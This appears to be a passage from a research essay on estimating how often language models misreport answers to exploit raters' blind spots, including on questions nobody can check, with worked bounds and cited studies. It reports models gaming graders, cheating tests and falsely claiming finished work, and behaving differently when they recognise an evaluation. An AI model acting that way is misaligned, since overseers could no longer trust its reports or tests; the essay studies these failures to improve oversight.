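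Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans. The two plans in a pair answered the same prompt at the same stage of training, but only one had earned a positive score. The researchers then showed each pair, in both orders, to the language model that wrote the plans and asked it which plan the simulator would rate higher.

| Position of the successful plan | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| First | 66.0% |
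| Second | 41.5% |
| Both orders together (882 predictions) | 53.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model chose whichever plan came first about 62% of the time, so a preference for the first position explains most of the difference between the two orders. Without testing the second order, the experimenters might have mistaken 66% for real skill.

The result counts against strategic exploitation of the simulator, in which the model chooses plans by accurately predicting the simulator's verdict. Liu and colleagues also take it as evidence that the model was exploiting the regulations rather than the simulator's preferences. That inference is weaker, because conditioned exploitation of the simulator remains possible. Reinforcement learning can reward a phrase that happens to score well with the simulator until the model uses it constantly, even if the model could never identify the phrase as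 the reason for a high score.

A model may also be better at writing plans that a rater likes than at comparing two finished plans. A fairer test would ask for predictions in several formats. It would also include a model trained to exploit the simulator, to confirm that the test can detect the ability.

### Hints, role-play and recognised tests

Three other explanations can still imitate or hide exploitation when an experimenter changes a model's beliefs about its rater.

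A model may treat information about the rater as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks a late version of the o3 model for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. Its written reasoning mentions the reward, but the answer alone could just as well come from a model that follows the most specific request in the prompt. Attributing the preference to a mathematician helps to separate exploiting the rater from following an instruction. A stricter control would keep the same rater and add that she won't see this answer. A model that exploits the rater should then ignore her preferences, while one that was following a hint might not.

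Role-play is harder to exclude. A model that reads about a careless rater may continue the story as such stories usually go, with an AI that takes advantage. Using documents that never describe AI behaviour reduces this risk but can't remove it, because models have already read a lot about AI systems that cheat. Role-play and exploitation can also overlap. If the role involves working out what the rater will accept and choosing a false answer for that reason, the answer still changes with the expected rater. The model might not play the same role elsewhere, so the experimenter should repeat the test in settings that don't resemble the story.

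Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model decides to follow users' preferences because it thinks that graders will reward this. The model is still trying to please a rater, in this case the person running the experiment, but the result looks like honesty. In another example, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and writes the code in the user's style. The researchers picked these examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

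Hints and role-play can make exploitation look more common than it is, while recognising the test can lead a model to exploit less than it otherwise would. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues put the information in training documents instead of the prompt. They found no clear case in the models' outputs of a model doubting the beliefs it had learned, but a model could have doubts without writing them down, and more capable models may be better at spotting false documents. Asking the model what it believes about its rater doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that has recognised the test can give the expected answer to that question too.

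## Errors that nobody can check

Suppose an experimenter has solved the problems discussed so far, so that the planted errors match the mistakes raters really make and the model changes its false answers when it expects a different rater. The results would still cover only questions whose answers the experimenter knows, so the experimenter could detect every error the rater missed. The original worry was about questions where nobody can check the answer, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

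### Three groups of questions

A model's raters may judge a question well, or they may get it wrong while the experimenter knows the right answer, in which case the question is a visible blind spot. There may also be questions where nobody can tell what the right answer is.

| Group | Raters' verdicts | Experimenter knows the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well judged | Usually right | Yes | Does this program sort an ordinary list? |
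| Visible blind spot | Usually wrong | Yes | Does this program work on empty input? |
| Uncheckable | Unknown | No | Would this AI system misbehave if it could do serious harm? |

The last example comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper about using AI agents to do alignment research. Researchers can't safely test a system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a fault), and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on questions like this, and that people's approval of an answer is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

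An experimenter can't fill in the table of rater errors and model errors for uncheckable questions, and can observe only whether the model and the rater agree. On a yes-or-no question, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, and disagreement means that one of them is wrong without showing which. Whatever the rate of agreement, any number of the model's answers could be false, from none to all.

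### Bounds on the overall rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Raters judge 700 of them well, and the model misreports on 2% of these, or 14. Another 100 are visible blind spots, where it misreports on 40%, or 40. Nobody can check the remaining 200. If u is the unknown rate of misreports among those 200, then

overall rate = (14 + 40 + 200u) / 1,000 = 5.4% + 20% × u.

| Assumption about the 200 uncheckable questions | Misreports among them | Overall rate |
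|---|---|---|
| The model never misreports | 0 | 5.4% |
| It behaves as on well-judged questions | 4 | 5.8% |
| It behaves as on visible blind spots | 80 | 13.4% |
| It always misreports | 200 | 25.4% |

The 13.4% estimate depends on an assumption that no result from the first 800 questions tests. Testing thousands more questions with known answers would make the 2% and the 40% more precise, but the range would still be 20 percentage points wide, because a fifth of the questions can't be checked.

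This also limits what we can learn from testing a remedy. If a new training method cut misreports on visible blind spots from 40% to 5%, the range would become 1.9% to 21.9%. The lower limit would fall by about two-thirds, but the upper limit would fall by only a seventh.

The upper limit assumes that the model knows the answer to every uncheckable question. If it knows only half of the answers, it can misreport on at most 100 questions, and the upper limit falls to 15.4%. But researchers usually check what a model knows by comparing its answers with the truth, which isn't available here. A probe could in principle replace the comparison, though they would have to trust it on questions where they couldn't test it.

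Canavan and colleagues show how that trust could be misplaced. They tested several methods for extracting truthful answers on a set of public statements, each labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the predictions of all but one type of method matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The researchers noticed because they had the correct labels. They point out that such labels wouldn't exist for the tasks these methods are meant for, such as detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method could fail at those tasks unnoticed until the consequences appeared.

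### Why uncheckable questions may be different

Uncheckable questions are often harder, which could move the rate of misreports in either direction. A model that doesn't know the answer can't misreport it, even if its reply is wrong. But difficulty also makes honest success less likely and bluffing more rewarding. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. They say such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. These tasks were visible blind spots at most, since the experimenters knew nobody could complete them.

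Difficulty can also make a model's internal signals less useful. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, and measured how much of the spread in each method's truth scores came from the maths. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, so the share would be close to 100%. Equal confidence about both would give roughly 50%. Every method that worked without correct labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that ranked right maths solutions above wrong ones well, so their confidence did little to distinguish questions the model could answer from questions with no answer.

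The pretraining data also differs between visible blind spots and uncheckable ones, which was one of Christiano's concerns about his held-out category. If an experimenter knows the answer to a question, the data may contain that answer, the common mistake and a correction of it. For an uncheckable question, the data contains no authoritative answer for the model to repeat, but it may also contain less about what raters believe, which would make their errors harder to imitate or exploit.

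Training can also widen the difference between errors that people can check and errors that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 50 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time. If training removes every error they catch, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain, so the hard-to-catch share rises from 50% to 90%. Experimenters can cause a similar problem when they use known answers to correct a model on visible blind spots. The correction leaves the model's errors on uncheckable questions in place, so the visible errors become a less representative sample.

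Some of those remaining errors may not resemble human errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Planting even accurate copies of human mistakes wouldn't prepare reviewers for such a case.

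### Questions that a model can recognise as tests

A model might also answer known-answer questions differently because it recognises them as tests. Models now commonly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

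*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes a model's awareness of a test from its sensitivity to the test, meaning that its behaviour changes as a result. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high on a measure that is supposed to require both. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting little about which way the behaviour changed or by how much.

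Two small bodies of evidence suggest different conclusions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

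Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model's guess about what the experimenter wants to find may therefore matter more than its awareness of being tested.

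Such effects would undermine the bounds as well as the estimate, because the bounds hold only if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. Suppose recognising the test halves the model's misreporting rate on all questions with known answers. In ordinary use, the model would then misreport on 4% of well-judged questions and 80% of visible blind spots. If it also misreported on 80% of the uncheckable questions, the overall rate would be 26.8%, above the supposed maximum of 25.4%.

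Experimenters can reduce this problem by mixing known-answer questions into ordinary work, so that nothing in the prompt or the format indicates a test. But a capable model can often tell from the question itself whether somebody could check the answer. For example, it may recognize that anyone can test how a program handles empty input by running it, but that nobody can yet observe how a future AI system will behave. Disguised tests therefore don't rule out the model described in the worst-case objection, which is honest only where someone can check.

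### Errors in the answer key

Some of the experimenter's own answers, called gold labels, are wrong, although the example so far has assumed they are right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a random sample when there were too many. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimate that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for a collection of sketches.

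Small error rates matter most where misreports are rare. If 1% of the gold labels for the 700 well-judged questions are wrong, a perfectly honest model that knows all the answers will appear to misreport on 7 of them, which is half of the 14 misreports in the example.

An error that the gold labels share with the raters has the opposite effect. The experimenter wrongly classifies the question as "well judged" and counts a model that repeats the mistake as correct, so the 5.4% is not a firm lower limit either. Shared mistakes are a realistic concern because Northcutt and colleagues found that the mislabelling in these collections was mainly systematic rather than random.

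They also compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet items whose labels they had corrected. The classifiers that agreed best with the original wrong labels did worst on the corrected ones. An experimenter who trusted the original labels would have ranked them the wrong way round on those items, although the rankings on the whole test set hardly changed.

Checking gold labels doesn't always produce better ones. Of 2,916 ImageNet labels that the workers rejected, most workers agreed on the algorithm's suggested replacement for only 1,428. For the rest, they thought both labels applied or neither did, or they reached no majority. Northcutt and colleagues left such items out when they calculated corrected accuracy, because the items had no clear answer to score against. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it removes the questions that people find hardest to settle.

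### Raters who know less than the experimenter

One response to this problem is to give raters less time, information or training than the experimenters have, so that the experimenters can still score work the raters can't reliably judge. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't. Wen and colleagues used a version of this idea in their reading experiment, which limited raters to three minutes.

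This approach produces many visible blind spots on difficult subjects, with natural errors in them. It also shows whether a method of helping raters works. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that success in such experiments can be misleading. They reanalysed a study in which people who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't consult the model at all, and longer conversations were associated with more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

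Having a rater correct a model's answers can help with a weak model and add nothing with a stronger one, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. A model is right 80% of the time, whether or not the rater knows the answer. If the rater overrules the model only when they know the answer, together they are right on 40% + 60% × 80% = 88% of the questions, better than either alone. Now suppose a stronger model is right 95% of the time, including on every question the rater can answer. Their joint accuracy is also 95%, and the rater catches none of the remaining errors. An experimenter who tested only the weaker model would conclude that the rater provides useful oversight.

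Recchia and colleagues then recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could research the answers online, and half also received suggestions from the model about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers stress that they tested only simple forms of assistance, so more elaborate ones might do better.

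Even a successful experiment of this kind would measure only the gap between non-experts and experts. A surgeon can correct a freelancer's mistake because surgeons already know the answer, and the model's training data probably includes what they wrote. Where the surgeons themselves are wrong, the experimenter has no one who can identify the error. A slower reading would reveal a hurried reader's errors, but some errors would remain after any amount of reading.

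### Extrapolating from easier questions

Experimenters could also measure how misreports change with difficulty and project the trend onto uncheckable questions. Suppose the 100 visible blind spots divide into four levels of difficulty, with 25 questions each:

| Level | Misreports out of 25 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 28% |
| 2 | 9 | 36% |
| 3 | 11 | 44% |
| 4 | 13 | 52% |

The average is still 40%, but the rate rises by 8 points per level. If the uncheckable questions form a fifth level, extending that trend in a straight line gives a predicted rate of 60%, which would make the overall rate 17.4% instead of 13.4%. The simple average ignores the trend, so it would miss this possible increase.

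But the prediction is imprecise. With only 25 questions per level, the 95% confidence interval for the fifth level runs from about 36% to 84%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 12.6% to 22.2%. More questions would narrow the interval, but it would still assume that the straight line continues to the fifth level. The rate could instead fall there because the model can no longer answer the questions correctly, or jump because the model can detect that nobody will check.

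Researchers can rehearse the extrapolation by hiding the results for level 4 and predicting them from levels 1 to 3. Repeated success would be evidence that trends tend to continue, at least within the range that people can check. In one such test, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, it did so only 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They knew which model the probe had worked for only because they had labels for the harder task. Bowkis and colleagues point out more generally that researchers can't directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they can't score performance on that task.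 They see a detailed theory of how models generalise as one possible solution, but nobody has one yet.

Uncheckable questions are also hard to place on the difficulty scale. Researchers can rate the difficulty of exam questions by how many students answer them correctly, or by how long experts take. Neither measure exists for a question that nobody has answered. The scale would have to measure difficulty for the model, and a question that is impossible for people may be easy for the model.

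### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that nobody can settle today will have answers later. Experimenters could record a model's answers and its raters' verdicts now and score both once the correct answers are known. In mathematics, this can take a long time. Finite simple groups are basic building blocks of symmetry, and the published proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work took 24 days. Most of the errors it exposed were minor, such as misprints, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

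The most substantial error concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a key component of the proof. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that a 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. This flawed argument had been part of one of the best-known proofs in mathematics for 40 years. The theorem is true, however, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

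A model asked in 2020 whether the theorem was true would have been correct to answer "yes", but the same answer to whether the published proof was sound would have been false, and every expert who relied on the literature would have accepted it. That false answer would count as a misreport only if the model had detected the gap. Experimenters who plan to wait therefore have to phrase their questions carefully and save whatever they will need to check what the model knew, such as the model itself.

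Unlike the other two replies, late answers narrow the bounds. Suppose 50 of the 200 uncheckable questions are settled within five years, and the model turns out to have misreported on 30 of them. Known misreports rise from 54 to 84, and the range for the overall rate becomes 8.4% to 23.4%, which is 15 points wide instead of 20. More importantly, the model answered those 50 questions when nobody could check them.

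Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding most of the wait by using research problems solved after a model's training data ends. Researchers already have the solutions, but the model has to answer without them. The raters must not know the solutions either, or their verdicts will be better than they would have been before the problems were solved. Using an older model gives researchers more solved problems to choose from, but the results may apply less well to newer models.

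The uncheckable questions that later get answers are not a random sample. Proofs are unusually suited to computer checking, but even they are checked unevenly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that only about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that came without it. Questions about how an AI system would use real power may stay open until it has that power. A model might also distinguish questions it predicts will eventually be settled from those it predicts will stay open.

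The answers to those questions may come too late to be useful. In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. Bowkis and colleagues argue that we can't rely on this process for the safety of powerful AI, because developers might deploy a dangerous system because of a mistaken assessment before anyone found the mistake.

### Combining the evidence

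Researchers could use all three approaches and have more confidence if the results agreed. Bowkis and colleagues warn that it is easy to become overconfident this way, because separate studies often share assumptions. Suppose that tests with less-informed raters and extrapolations from easier questions both indicate a low rate of misreports, and that each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their flaws were independent, both would mislead only 4% of the time. But both assume that the model treats checkable and uncheckable questions alike. If the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, both would mislead 20% of the time, and the second result would add no further confidence.

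Late answers depend less on that assumption, because nobody could check the questions when the model answered them. Even a few late answers could therefore be more informative about the 200 uncheckable questions than many additional questions with known answers.
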